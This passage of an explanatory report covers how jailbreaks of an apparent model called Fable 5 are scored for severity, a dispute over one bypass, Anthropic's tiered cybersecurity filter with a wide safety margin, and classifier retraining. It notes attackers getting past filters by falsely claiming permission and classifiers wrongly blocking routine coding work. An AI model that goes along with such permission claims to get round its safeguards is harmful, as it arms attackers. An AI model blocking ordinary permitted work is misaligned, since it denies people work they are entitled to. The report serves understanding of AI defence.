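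If a jailbreak gives attackers no capability gain over existing tools, scoring stops and the result is 0, however broad or easy the technique is. This addresses a weakness of counting universal jailbreaks, since a universal jailbreak may provide only textbook material.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score 0, even though the model behaves the same way, because an attacker could find the flaw with any scanner.

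The scale also separates skill in computer security from skill with language models. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into an attack. A jailbreak can therefore be hard to use but very valuable to anyone who manages it.

In the Fable 5 case, the two sides disagree about how the bypass would score on this scale. Anthropic says other available models could do everything the bypass allowed, which would make both the capability gain and the overall severity 0. Officials claimed the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos 5, which would make both capability gain and breadth high. The scale helps identify the tests needed to resolve this disagreement, which would measure how far the technique extends.

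One party to the dispute drafted the scale, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the partners working on it. In an outside analysis, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends that the government have its own process for collecting jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and deciding how to respond. It also proposes monthly meetings at which CAISI, the National Security Agency and developers would review whether attackers or defenders are gaining ground.

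### False positives and the safety margin

A company can make its filters harder to beat by also blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material. Anthropic says that the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June reached only such material.

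The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until the company can identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
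| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

Security professionals do many of the tasks in the second category every day. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with whose permission, and a filter usually cannot check either from the text. Attackers in Cisco Talos's logs exploited this by claiming to have permission. Blocking the whole category stops such lies from working, but it also blocks professionals who do have permission.

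Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier it added in June flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8. Users therefore still get an answer after a false positive, though from a weaker model, which makes a wide margin easier to tolerate.

In August, Anthropic loosened its biology classifier to allow more benign work. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. The company checked that the new version allowed more benign work and still generally triggered on harmful content and on research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Much of the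 change consisted of rewriting rules, which is the flexibility that the original method promised. However, checking that a filter still triggers on known kinds of content doesn't show how well it resists people trying to evade it.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which is why it combines filters with monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks quickly.
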